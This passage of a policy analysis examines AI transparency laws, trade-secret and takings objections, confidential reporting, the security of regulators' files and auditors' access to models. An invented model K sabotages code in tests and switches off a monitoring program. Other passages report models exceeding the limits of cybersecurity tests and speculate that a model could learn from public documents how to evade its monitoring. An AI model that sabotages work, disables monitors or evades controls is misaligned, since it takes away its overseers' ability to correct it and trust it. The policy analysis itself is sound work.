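California can defend disclosure rules as a condition of doing business there. A developer that dislikes the condition can leave, just as Monsanto could have kept its later data secret by not registering its pesticides. Hattingh thinks this makes a law like AB 2013 look more like a bargain than a seizure, except where it covers products released before the law existed, since companies cannot now opt out of those. Musser reports that some scholars believe a state can avoid any takings claim simply by not promising secrecy, while others object that a state may not make companies give up a constitutional right to get a licence.

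The Supreme Court limited the bargain argument in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), which concerned a federal programme that made raisin growers hand over part of their crop. It held that selling produce is not a special benefit that the government can grant on condition that growers give up some of what they grow. The Court distinguished *Monsanto*, which it said was about dangerous products and information on their dangers.

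Reports on internal use fit that distinction fairly well, because they concern the danger of the model itself. They are much harder to justify as a bargain, because a company that never sells a model gets no access to the state's market for that model in return for its report. A company can avoid AB 2013 by keeping a product out of California, but to avoid a duty on internal use it might have to move its research, and even that might not put it outside the law. New York and Illinois have a slightly stronger argument for a bargain because they already require a current disclosure statement before a large developer may operate, although permission to carry on a lawful business is still a small benefit.

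A state would do better to argue that disclosure protects the public from danger. Musser notes that governments need not always compensate owners for property they take in an emergency, and that states have traditionally had more freedom to regulate property to protect public health. He thinks requiring developers to disclose their safety testing procedures is arguably an extension of those principles, but no court has ruled on that argument.

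### Whether today's exemptions bind later legislatures

Hattingh argues that the present period matters because the industry's expectations are still forming. If companies invest for years under laws that exempt trade secrets, they will have a better case against a legislature that removes the exemption. Confidential channels, the usual answer to the trade-secret objection, can therefore make it harder to require publication later.

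How much harder depends on what the later legislature does. If in 2029 it published summaries that developers had filed in confidence since 2026, it would be in the same position as the pesticide agency with the 1972–78 data, and would probably owe compensation for any real secrets in them. If it changed the rule only for reports filed after a stated date, it would be doing what Congress did in 1978. Congress won that part of the case, even though some of the research behind a later submission might have been older than the new rule.

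Companies can respond to the second approach that Monsanto could withhold its data by giving up a registration, while a developer under a compulsory reporting duty has no such choice. A court might then ask what the developer expected when it invented the method, not when it filed the report. Hattingh frames the test this way in xAI's case. Under that test, a method invented in 2026 under an exemption would have some protection in 2029, but the protection would matter less as the method became outdated.

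The same reasoning weakens xAI's claim over time. The company was founded in 2023 and could not have known about AB 2013 when it gathered its first datasets, but it could have known after September 2024. The "highly regulated" label also fits better now, since frontier AI had almost no rules of its own in 2023 and now has several statutes. xAI objects that on this logic a state can defeat a company's expectations by regulating more. The objection has some force, because this logic would remove protection in the industries where governments demand the most information.

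A legislature can limit the problem when it drafts the law. Musser suggests that it not promise permanent secrecy, and that it state clearly what the government may disclose and when. An open-ended power to publish would push developers towards vaguer summaries. It might work better to promise confidentiality for a fixed term, such as five years, after which the state may publish. Congress used fixed terms in 1978, when it gave companies ten years of exclusive use for some new pesticide data. A developer that files under such a rule could hardly claim to have expected longer protection, and most training methods would have lost much of their value by the time the term ended.

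## Confidential reporting to a regulator and where it can fail

A confidential channel is a legal route for reporting to an agency that bars the agency from publishing what it learns. To judge how well such a channel answers the trade-secret and takings objections, suppose the developer in the invented example files its report on model K in California. The report uses the detailed wording and includes the sabotage test and the incident in which K switched off a monitoring program.

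### How California moved the assessments out of public view

In September 2025, legislators amended SB 53 to replace publication of the internal-use assessments with confidential summaries for the Office of Emergency Services, according to *Senate Third Reading SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the floor vote.

The change addressed the complaint that rivals would read the assessments, but opposition continued. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups called quarterly reports unnecessary and warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might get hold of the summaries without "ironclad safeguards" at the office. They also wanted the law to exempt trade secrets and confidential information from disclosure altogether, which they thought would work better than making companies justify redactions. Anthropic supported the bill and counted the confidential summaries among duties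 that would formalise what it and many other developers already did.

The trade groups' objection had shifted from the publication of the summaries to the office's custody of them. Legislative staff thought the office might spend in the low millions of dollars a year on all its duties under the law, including reading the summaries, reviewing incident reports and writing annual reports. That would pay for a small team in an agency that usually handles fires, floods and earthquakes.

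### Who can obtain the report in California

A journalist or competitor would probably start with the California Public Records Act, which lets anyone request documents from a state agency. SB 53 exempts reports on internal-use assessments from that act, along with incident reports and reports from employees, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, a legal research site. The exemption covers the whole document, so the developer does not have to prove that each item is a trade secret. It therefore covers information like K's failure rate on the sabotage test, which might not qualify as a trade secret by itself.

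An exemption under California's public records act lets an agency refuse a request for a document, but the agency can generally still release the document voluntarily unless another law forbids it. SB 53 limits that discretion by requiring the Office of Emergency Services to let only staff with a specific need to know see the reports and to protect them from everyone else. It sets no penalty of its own for an official who breaks this rule.

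The office and the attorney general may pass incident reports and employees' reports to the Legislature, the governor, federal agencies and other state bodies, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. This sharing power does not list internal-use summaries, so the report on K should stay where the developer sent it. But if the developer also files the monitoring incident separately as a critical safety incident, a federal agency could receive an account of it, and federal law would govern that copy.

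A legislative committee or a party to a lawsuit could also demand the report, and the records exemption does not protect it from a subpoena. The office could claim a legal privilege for confidential official information, and a judge could order the parties not to disclose the report. A litigant would more likely ask the developer, because it holds the full assessment as well as the summary.

The public learns very little. From 1 January 2027 the office must publish a yearly report of anonymised and aggregated information, but only about critical safety incidents. State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an official list of reports due to the Legislature, describes it the same way. SB 53 does not provide for a public digest of the internal-use summaries.

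| Item in the report on K | How the public could learn of it |
|---|---|
| Existence and capability level | The developer announces K or releases it |
| Share of research work | The developer chooses to publish a figure |
| Permissions | The developer's published framework describes them in general terms |
| Sabotage test results | The developer releases K and summarises its assessments in the transparency report |
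| Monitoring incident | The state counts it in the yearly totals, if it meets the definition of a critical safety incident |
| Safeguards | The published framework describes them, apart from redactions |

Even the yearly totals may not be very useful. Only a few companies are large frontier developers, so a detailed breakdown could identify the company behind an incident, and readers would learn almost nothing from a total of two or three incidents without details.

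### Wider sharing in New York, stricter limits in the European Union

New York's Department of Financial Services may share the summary with other government bodies. This makes the report more useful, because an official who does not understand the sabotage test can consult someone who does. But sharing also creates more copies, held by people who did not make the original promise of confidentiality.

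In the European Union, Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who helps apply the Act to respect the confidentiality of trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need to assess a risk or use their powers, and they must protect it with adequate cybersecurity and delete it once they no longer need it. An EU official who wanted K's exact chip count would therefore have to explain why a proportion of the company's computing power would not be enough. SB 53 has no comparable rule on deletion, so years of summaries could build up in the California office.

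Article 78 allows disclosures that EU trade secrets law permits, such as those that reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. The EU's general rules on access to documents let the Commission refuse to release a document if doing so would harm a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. California's exemption for the summaries has no such override. But much of the information about K might never reach EU regulators while the model stays off the market.

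### What federal law protects

The Trade Secrets Act, which does not apply to the California office, makes it a crime for a federal employee to reveal a company's trade secrets or confidential business data unless the disclosure is "authorized by law". Offenders can go to prison for up to a year and must lose their jobs.

The exception for authorised disclosures is broad. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), a dispute over a carmaker's reports on its employment of women and minorities, the Supreme Court accepted that an agency's own regulation can authorise disclosure, provided that Congress gave the agency power to make the regulation and the agency followed the proper procedure. The Court also held that a company cannot sue under the Trade Secrets Act, although it can ask a judge to review an agency's decision to release a document. A developer that files reports under one set of disclosure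 rules therefore risks a later administration changing them. Its remaining protection would be a takings claim like Monsanto's, which provides compensation only after the secret has been disclosed.

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets the public request federal records, but its Exemption 4 allows agencies to withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. For decades, courts asked whether release would cause the company substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case about a South Dakota newspaper's request to the Department of Agriculture for individual shops' food stamp revenue. The Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. It did not decide whether the promise is necessary.

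The ruling would help K's developer keep its failure rate secret, because the company would no longer need to show that a rival could profit from the number. It would not help much with the share of research done by AI if the company regularly publishes similar figures. Since 2016, FOIA has also required an agency to foresee harm to an interest the exemption protects before withholding information, and lower courts are still working out how much of the old test this requirement restores.

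FOIA does not authorise agencies to withhold anything from Congress. A committee that obtained the report could release it, and the Constitution protects members from being sued or prosecuted for what they say in debate. This risk grew when Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 elections. Incoming committee chairs have promised oversight of AI companies, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Committees can demand documents from developers directly, so having the report on file with a federal agency adds less exposure than companies might fear, and mainly helps a committee know which document to ask for.

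Officials who leave for industry are a harder problem because they can do damage without disclosing a document. An agency that can understand K's sabotage test will probably need staff who have worked at the few companies that run such tests, and those companies are also the most likely to hire them next. The Trade Secrets Act refers to a person "being an officer or employee", which seems to leave out former officials. Ordinary trade secrets law still forbids them to pass on K's training method, but it is much less effective when they steer a new employer away from an approach that a report showed had failed. Most rules on former officials restrict lobbying the old agency, not working for a company whose rival's files they have read. A temporary bar on technical jobs at other frontier developers would deal with this directly, but would make it harder to recruit good staff.

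### How the FDA and the EPA handle company secrets

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long handled sensitive information about products not yet on sale. Under its regulations, officials normally won't confirm that an application for a new drug exists before approval, unless the company has already made it public. While the application is pending, the agency may summarise selected safety data so that outsiders can discuss a specific question, for example at an open meeting of its advisers. After approval, it releases a summary of the evidence and the test protocols, except for any protocol the company shows to be a trade secret. Manufacturing methods stay confidential throughout.

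A similar rule for AI would keep K's existence confidential until its developer announced it, and K's training method confidential permanently. The failure rate would eventually become public, and the developer would have to justify keeping the sabotage test secret.

A model that never leaves the company has no approval date to set the timing of disclosure. A better parallel is a drug whose application the company has abandoned. The FDA can generally release that drug's safety data, barring extraordinary circumstances. A state could likewise publish K's test results and incidents when the developer retires the model, by which time they would be of little use to a rival.

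Drug law also forbids "any person" to use or reveal secret methods learned through the FDA's main regulatory powers. That wording covers former staff, so it is a better template than the Trade Secrets Act. The FDA can still change some of its disclosure policies under this law. In 2025 it began to publish its letters declining to approve drugs, with trade secrets removed, after treating most such letters as confidential for decades.

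The Environmental Protection Agency checks whether companies' secrecy claims about industrial chemicals are valid. Since Congress rewrote the Toxic Substances Control Act in 2016, a company has had to justify most claims when it files the information. The agency must review nearly all claims about a chemical's identity and at least a quarter of the others. If it rejects a claim, it notifies the company before releasing the information, and the company can sue. An approved claim generally lasts ten years unless the company renews it. Companies generally cannot keep health and safety studies secret, though they may withhold parts that would reveal how they make a chemical.

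For K, this approach would assess separately the items that SB 53 protects as a single document. The developer's confidentiality claim would probably fail for the percentage of experiments that K designs, but succeed for the remark that most of them concern training data. The results of the sabotage test would count as safety data. Ten years of confidentiality would be far too long for most training methods.

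The workload would be manageable. If ten developers each filed six items every quarter, the office would receive 240 items a year, a quarter of which is 60. The bigger problem is that developers will write more cautiously if they expect officials to review and possibly release each item than if they know the whole document is exempt. California could have developers mark the secret parts of their summaries and review those claims only when the state wants to publish something.

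### The complaint that secrecy hides too much

Under confidential reporting, the public has to trust the agency as well as the company. If the California office filed away the report on K without noticing that the model had sabotaged code in 3 of 200 trials, no outsider would know. The state could reduce this problem, without revealing any secrets, by publishing how many developers filed summaries, how many reported that a model had crossed a risk threshold, and how often officials asked follow-up questions.

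The sharpest dispute over secrecy concerns a voluntary federal framework for early access to AI models. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, told officials to create it. Under the framework, developers could give the government up to 30 days of access to a powerful new model before anyone else, and "trusted partners" could also use the model early. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported in August that the framework was complete, but the official who confirmed this gave no details of its contents. The White House then discussed it with leading AI companies.

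Most of what outsiders know about the rules comes from people familiar with that meeting. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the framework apparently covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, though one source said officials had not clearly defined those terms. Companies were to hand over models nearly ready for launch, and the government would hold them in high-security environments and keep detailed logs of access.

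The reported rules also limit employees' access during the review, which Nolan took to mean that a company's own staff might have to stop or reduce their use of the model. If that reading is right, the framework restricts internal use more than any of the state laws, which let a developer keep using K while it writes its report. But the limit would apply only to models submitted before release, so the developer could use K internally for a year without submitting it and face the limit only when K was almost ready for customers.

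In August, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, asked four federal agencies for the rules under FOIA, and it sued on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) argues that companies left out of the programme cannot find out why, and that courts cannot review rules they cannot see. The group asked for the framework's text, the participants' identities and the criteria for access, but not for the classified tests used to decide which models qualify. It pointed out that OpenAI had published a 37-page technical report on the Hugging Face attack within about six weeks, alongside an independent analysis based on some 1,300 agent transcripts. This is good evidence that a company can explain a serious failure in detail without ruining itself. It is weaker evidence of how much a company would disclose if no victim had already gone public.

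The agencies found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld all of them, telling the group on 30 October that every page was exempt, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September. The seven-page framework was among the withheld records. The government cited FOIA's exemption for classified national security information among its reasons, although a White House official had described the framework as unclassified in August. Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the exemptions by early November.

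The government used Exemption 4, along with other exemptions, to withhold 28 records that identified trusted partners cleared for early access to a model. It argued that the names came from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted. A customer list can be a trade secret, but a rule that protects the list can also conceal the government's decisions about who may use a model first.

Some critics say this secrecy favours large companies. Participating firms know what the government expects and can plan a release around it, while smaller firms have to guess. Stan (2026) wrote in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, and that a coalition from the left and the right wanted the framework published. Nolan's sources said customers might come to prefer closed models with the government's approval. But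 the framework could also help developers of models with downloadable weights, who apparently escape the review and any delay it causes. Nobody has yet shown that the framework has changed which companies win customers.

Favouritism is a more serious concern than the competitive head start. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that officials could secretly give one political party's national committee early access to a model and deny it to the other. The example is hypothetical, but nobody outside the programme could currently rule it out. The government has a plausible reason to keep its test thresholds secret, since a developer could tune a model to score just below them, but that reason does not apply to the procedure, the legal basis or the criteria for choosing partners. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reports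 that in mid-October it was still unclear even which models the framework covered.

### Two remedies for redactions

Hattingh's proposals deal with redactions in the public frameworks. SB 53 as enacted still has no procedure for challenging those redactions, though it requires developers to keep the unredacted text for five years.

Hattingh would first add a public-interest exception. Under his draft clause, a developer could not redact a trade secret if the public needed it in order to be reasonably informed about a model's catastrophic risks or how the company manages them. Redactions to protect public safety or national security would remain lawful, and a statute could state explicitly that model weights stay secret. He expects the exception to apply rarely, because a developer could usually convey the risk without disclosing the secret.

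He also proposes a procedure for settling disputes over redactions. The developer would send its redactions and reasons to the attorney general, who would check them against the legal standard. If the attorney general objected, the developer could argue its case or offer another way to convey the information, and would then publish a revised version. He notes that federal rules on hazardous chemicals already let the government contest secrecy claims and let members of the public petition for a challenge. He doubts that auditors could settle these disputes, because the developer chooses them and they may lack the expertise or interest.

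Suppose K's developer redacted the whole sabotage test from its framework. The attorney general might accept that the 500 training examples were secret, but object that readers needed to know whether the testers had first trained K to sabotage code. The company could then publish that fact and keep the examples secret, and the public would understand the test result.

Cases where no such compromise exists are harder, such as a test that a rival could reconstruct from its basic idea. Under the exception, the developer would have to publish the test, and it could respond by describing its tests more vaguely from the start. An attorney general could not contest the missing details, because they would not appear as redactions. This limit applies with more force to the confidential summaries, because SB 53 does not set out a procedure for officials to demand the underlying assessment. Giving officials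 that power would make omissions easier to catch, but it would also put the most sensitive details in the state's files.

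## Whether oversight makes theft of models and methods easier

Confidentiality rules bind officials, journalists and litigants, but they don't stop hackers or spies. The security objection is that oversight gives hackers and spies more chances to steal models and methods. Someone who stole the weights of a model like K could run it without the developer's monitoring and retrain it to stop refusing requests, and nobody could recall the copy.

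### Four routes to theft

Oversight could help a thief by creating another copy of valuable information, publicising a company's defences, giving more people access, or listing which company holds what.

| Route | What a thief could gain | Which interventions open it |
|---|---|---|
| An agency keeps its own copy | Anything from a short summary to the weights, possibly from a less well-guarded building | Reporting, for documents; inspection and prior approval, for test records and perhaps weights |
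| The public can read about the defences | Hints about which protections exist and which are missing | Reporting and audit, where the law requires publication |
| More people have access | Another person to bribe, deceive or hack | Audit and inspection |
| A list shows which company holds what | A target, and perhaps a good time to attack | Prior approval and registration; reporting, if summaries name unreleased models |

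The agency's copy is the most serious of these because it could be the model itself. No state law requires developers to hand over weights, but the proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would let the Department of Energy request them, as Kwon and Casper note. The department looks after the country's nuclear weapons, so it is better prepared than most agencies to guard the weights. But an agency can test a model without its own copy of the weights, because its staff can work on the developer's machines.

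The list of developers is the least worrying disclosure. New York's register will not show which systems a developer runs internally, as Kwon and Casper point out, and foreign intelligence services already know who the leading developers are. Those services would learn more from a summary that named K, though they probably assume that these companies keep their best models in-house for a while.

Auditors' laptops and their firm's network are outside the developer's control, and a firm that audits several developers may hold notes on all of them. The number of extra people with access is therefore a poor measure of the risk from auditors. If 200 employees can already open K's test records, six auditors add only 3%.

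### Published descriptions of defences

The Business Software Alliance's warning about a "roadmap for bad actors" was about the August 2025 draft of SB 53. That draft required developers to publish their testing procedures, their safeguards, how they judged whether the safeguards worked, and how they secured unreleased weights against people inside and outside the company.

The law the California Legislature passed still requires a developer to describe in its published framework how it approaches protecting unreleased weights. But the developer may redact whatever is necessary to protect its cybersecurity, its trade secrets, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it only as far as the reason for the redaction allows, so it can omit an explanation that would help an attacker. Legislators accepted part of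 the industry's premise, writing in their findings that incident reports and internal-use assessments may contain information that "could threaten public safety" if made public.

With those exceptions, the roadmap argument has little force against the enacted law. Security engineers generally try to build systems that stay safe even when an attacker knows everything about the design except the keys or passwords. If a developer discloses that two people must approve any copying of weights, a competent thief learns little, because he would have guessed it. Disclosing a list of gaps is much more dangerous. In K's case, it would do little harm to publish that a second model checks every action, but it would be very useful to an intruder to know which 4 of the 100 planted violations that model missed.

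The model itself might also use the description. Developers train models partly on text from the web, so a detailed public account of how a company monitors K could end up in the training data of K's successor. If that model tried to get around its controls, it would have some idea of what to avoid. This danger is speculative, but it is a reason to keep the details of monitoring out of public documents even if human thieves would gain nothing from them.

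The exceptions have a drawback, because a company with poor security has the most to hide and readers cannot tell its redactions from those of a company protecting a good system.

### The break-in at CISA's chemical database

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend federal civilian networks, ran a database called the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, in which companies with dangerous chemicals had to report what they stored and how. High-risk sites also had to submit an analysis of their weaknesses and a plan describing their fences, alarms and computer defences. Companies also sent in personal details of staff and visitors so the government could check them for terrorist links. A store of AI developers' safety reports would be more like this database than like an ordinary file of business secrets.

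On 23 January 2024 an intruder got into the system through a remote-access device made by the software company Ivanti. The intruder installed a program for running commands on the device and used the program several times over two days. CISA (2024) told the facilities in a June letter that it had found no evidence that the intruder took data or got beyond the device.

That April, the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent, had sent Congress a less reassuring notice, which Senator Charles Grassley (2025) attached to a letter pressing CISA for answers. Officials admitted they could not confidently rule out theft, because the "antiquated" system gave them so little visibility. CISA had encrypted the data but kept copies of the keys in the same environment, though it believed the intruder could not see them. The intruder's methods matched those of state-sponsored hackers, but CISA had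 not identified the culprit.

Several details of the case should worry anyone who wants a regulator to hold security plans. Four days before the intrusion began, CISA had ordered federal agencies to protect themselves against flaws in the same Ivanti product. CISA's director told Grassley that the agency had complied quickly with its own order, yet the attackers compromised two of its systems. CPO Magazine's *CISA Warns Chemical Facilities of Data Theft* reports that the chemical security programme had expired in July 2023, so CISA still held the database six months after its purpose had ended. Some of the files could have been there since 2007.

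CISA took the system offline on 26 January but did not write to the facilities until 20 June. TechTarget's *CISA discloses breach of Chemical Security Assessment Tool* reported that this letter was the first official disclosure, although officials had confirmed the breach to journalists from March. The database held personal details of 506,191 people, but CISA had never collected their addresses, so it had to ask the companies to pass on the warning voluntarily. CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification* offered 18 months of identity protection to people whose details companies had submitted since December 2015.

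Nobody has shown that the intruder read any security plans or that an attack on a chemical plant followed. The Department of Homeland Security also thought that much of the information, apart from the personal details, might already be public. The breach is therefore good evidence that a specialist agency can fail to protect companies' security files, but much weaker evidence of how much harm such a failure causes.

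A delay in telling companies about a breach would matter a great deal for AI. A developer can change how it monitors a model within days of learning that a thief may have read a description of its monitoring, whereas a chemical plant cannot easily move its fences. SB 53 sets no deadline for the Office of Emergency Services to warn a developer after a breach. A deadline of a day or two would be very easy to add, as would a rule that the office delete old summaries.

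### The security of the offices that receive AI reports

California's state government has a poor record on computer security. The California State Auditor (2025) has listed information security as a high-risk issue since 2013. The state's Department of Technology uses audits and technical tests to score agencies from 0 to 4. Its minimum is 2.0, which means an agency has worked out procedures for running its basic security measures. In July 2025 the average for agencies under the governor's direct authority was 1.6, and most scored below the minimum.

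The average does not show how the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) scored. The office's review of its own internal controls, the *2025 Leadership Accountability Report* (2025), lists only one risk, the loss of experienced staff, and does not mention whether the AI reports are kept safe. About 11% of the workforce was within five years of being eligible to retire. The office does have specialists nearby, since the web page of the state's cyber defence unit, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, links to the portal where developers file their summaries. A legislative committee could usefully ask whether those specialists also guard the files.

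These figures support the trade groups that wanted "ironclad safeguards" at the office. They do not apply to New York's Department of Financial Services or Illinois's emergency management agency, which run their own systems.

### What the thief would find

Weak security at an agency matters less if the agency holds little worth stealing. The expected annual loss from storing something is the chance of theft that year multiplied by the damage the theft would do. The numbers below are invented, on the assumption that an agency would guard weights more carefully than a summary. Damage includes harm to both the developer and the public.

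| What the agency holds about one model | Chance of theft in a year | Damage if stolen | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1% | $10 billion | $100 million |
| Detailed test results | 2% | $200 million | $4 million |
| Two-page summary | 5% | $5 million | $250,000 |

The summary is five times as likely to leak as the weights, but the expected loss is 400 times smaller. Even if someone stole the summary every year, the annual loss would be $5 million, a twentieth of the expected loss for the weights. The theft objection is therefore very strong against an agency that collects weights but weak against the summaries that California now receives, unless stealing two pages could do damage comparable to stealing the model.

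The estimate in the middle row is the least certain. Tests for catastrophic risk include checking whether a model can help somebody make a biological or chemical weapon, and a complete record of such a test might contain the model's answers. If including those answers raised the damage to $5 billion, the expected loss would be $100 million, the same as for the weights. An agency that wants detailed results should leave the complete records with the developer and take the scores, the method and a description of what went wrong.

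The table also covers only one developer. If an agency held model weights from ten, a single break-in could expose them all, and holding so many would attract more capable thieves. The reported custody rules for the federal early-access programme, which include high-security environments and access logs, suggest that its officials recognise the danger.

### Whether outside scrutiny makes developers safer

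The developer holds the weights whether or not an agency does, so a thief can always target the developer instead. Supporters of oversight reply that outside scrutiny can make theft from the developer harder. A company has good commercial reasons to protect its models, but it would bear only part of the damage if a hostile state stole one, so it will tend to spend less on security than the public would want.

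If theft from the developer would also cost $10 billion, the invented numbers imply that scrutiny would have to cut the yearly chance of that theft by more than 0.04 percentage points to justify an agency's holding detailed test results. An agency that held the weights would have to cut the chance by more than a full percentage point, say from 3% to below 2%, to make up for the risk it added. Almost any improvement would justify holding a summary, though a summary that nobody checks may not produce one.

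California's law provides some pressure of this kind. A developer that publishes a promise about securing its weights must keep it or face a penalty. The law protects employees who assess the risk of critical safety incidents from retaliation if they report a broken promise to the attorney general. They may also report badly guarded weights that pose a specific and substantial danger to the public, because the definition of catastrophic risk includes the way a company stores a model. In Illinois, auditors will check from 2028 whether developers follow their frameworks, which is a better test of security than relying on the company's own account.

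California's own agencies provide modest evidence that audits improve security. Between April 2023 and May 2025, the Department of Technology increased its compliance-checking staff by 26%, and by August 2025 it had audited every agency that was due. The average security score rose over roughly the same period, though other causes may explain the rise. The score was still below the minimum after 12 years on the auditor's high-risk list, and government departments with old computers are a poor stand-in for AI companies.

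The state laws make developers describe their security practices but not publish the results of security tests, so evidence about their security comes mainly from their failures. In the most informative recent case, OpenAI took a week to trace an attack on Hugging Face to its own agents. A company that misses that much hostile activity from its own systems might also miss a thief. The comparison is imperfect, because the attack came from a cybersecurity evaluation and developers may watch their stored weights more closely than their test environments. The case also does not show how well other companies would have done.

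Internal use also gives an intruder more ways to do harm. Kwon and Casper warn that an employee with the right permissions could turn an internal AI system towards harmful ends, deliberately or by accident. An intruder who took over that employee's account could do the same, for example by using the system to edit the code that trains later models, without copying the weights. A regulator that asked only how the weights are secured would miss this risk, which is one reason to have developers report permissions as well.

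Neither the company's defences nor the state's will stop every theft, and California may not learn of one that succeeds. Its narrow definition of a reportable incident spares companies from reporting clerical errors, but it also exempts deliberate theft that has not yet hurt anyone. If a foreign government copied K's weights tomorrow, the developer would not have to report the theft on that basis alone. The European Union's Code of Practice requires its signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches even if they never release the model. California could close the gap by requiring developers to report any confirmed theft of their weights. The report need not describe the defences that failed.

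## Letting outside auditors examine a model without giving them its weights

An auditor, like an agency, can test a model on the developer's machines without holding a copy of it, so a break-in at the auditor's office would not expose the model. Developers have tried arrangements that range from ordinary queries to outside researchers working in the company's offices. Auditors generally learn more with deeper access, but they also come away with more information that could leak.

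| Arrangement | What the auditor sees | What can leak | What the auditor cannot learn | How mature it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Answers to its prompts | The auditor's questions, to the developer | Abilities that refusals and filters conceal | Routine |
| Queries with safeguards off or reasoning visible | Answers without refusals, and sometimes the model's working notes | Dangerous answers, and reasoning that rivals could copy | What happens inside the model | Regular practice with a few trusted evaluators |
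| Remote white-box access | Results of its own code, which the developer runs on the model | Details of the model's design | Anything the developer refuses to run | Rare for the largest models |
| Secure enclave | Results that both sides agreed to release | Little, if the hardware and software are sound | Whether staff use the same model | Trials with small models |
| Work on site | Documents, code, records and staff | Whatever the reviewer remembers | Anything outside the agreed scope | Several short visits in 2026 |
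| Embedded evaluators | The same, for months | The same, over a longer period | Depends on the contract | First agreements in autumn 2026 |

### Queries, with and without safeguards

In the simplest arrangement, the auditor sends prompts and reads the answers, as a customer would. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) calls this black-box access. It reveals little about how the developer built the model, although an auditor who tests an unreleased model learns that it exists and roughly how capable it is.

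The auditor's own secrets are more exposed, because the developer can read the test questions. If those questions end up in training data, the next model may score well only because it has seen the answers. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models.

Governments already test models before release. According to PYMNTS's *Google, Microsoft, xAI Agree to US Government Oversight of New AI Models* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed that month to give CAISI early access, which OpenAI and Anthropic were already doing. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in a survey (2025) that it had also given early versions of its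 o3 model to Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

These tests have found faults. OpenAI credits CAISI with discovering two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used them to take over the session and impersonate the user on other websites. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that both institutes also tested non-public versions of the filters OpenAI and Anthropic use to block harmful requests, and found ways around them. The companies then fixed these weaknesses. But a regulator can learn little from such results about how a developer's own staff use a model.

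A model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to fulfil it, so evaluators ask for versions without refusals or filters. Some also ask for the chain of thought, the working notes a model writes before it answers, which can help show whether the model was unable to do a task or held back. For its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought, all over a remote connection.

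With this access, the evaluator holds sensitive model outputs on its own systems, and evaluators get hacked too. In March 2026 an attacker stole a METR key for using public models. A researcher had run AI agents on a personal server, and a flaw in an AI-written program silently disabled the login, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. The researcher had no access to sensitive material. But in its account of the year's two security incidents, METR (2026) also admitted that outsiders could in principle have reached some sensitive model outputs, though it believes none did.

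The security objection is therefore fair for model outputs. But METR's systems held no copy of any company's secret weights, which limited the damage.

Accidents during testing are a separate danger. In August 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had acted beyond the intended limits of cybersecurity tests at two outside partners, and noted that such tests sometimes deliberately lower a model's safeguards. Accidents also happen in developers' own tests. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's own cybersecurity evaluation had let agents reach Hugging Face.

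### Sending code to the model

Auditors have to look inside a model to answer some questions. With grey-box access, an auditor sees part of the model's internal state, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. With white-box access, the auditor can examine everything, including the numbers the model computes as it runs, and can retrain it to check for hidden abilities. Charnock, Tlaie and their co-authors argue that deeper access makes a test less likely to miss a dangerous ability.

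An auditor can examine a model without receiving its weights by writing code for the developer to run and getting back only the results. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a simple version at Dailymotion, a French video platform. The company put its data on a secure server and gave outside researchers invented data so that they could write their code without seeing the real records. The researchers submitted the code with an explanation, and Dailymotion approved and ran it. The researchers found that the platform's algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos.

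Limiting the size of an auditor's results protects the weights very well. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. If the auditor's code can send out no more than a megabyte of results a day, smuggling out the weights that way would take a million days, or more than 2,700 years.

The same limit does almost nothing to protect smaller secrets, because a paragraph describing a training method is only about a kilobyte. Charnock and colleagues point out that researchers have already worked out details of models' size and architecture from next-word probabilities. To protect such secrets, the developer has to read the auditor's code before running it.

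Letting the developer review an auditor's proposed tests gives it a veto. In the trials that Beers and Toner describe, the system's owner could reject any question. They suggest that legislation could compel companies to run important research that the companies would rather decline. The review also shows the developer what the auditor is looking for. If the developer reads the code for a new sabotage test, it can train its next model to pass.

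### How an enclave test works

Secure enclaves offer a way to protect both sides at once. An enclave is a part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so that even the computer's owner cannot read what is inside. Trask and colleagues describe how a developer and an auditor can use one:

1. The chip's manufacturer builds a secret number into each chip and publishes certificates. With these, anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
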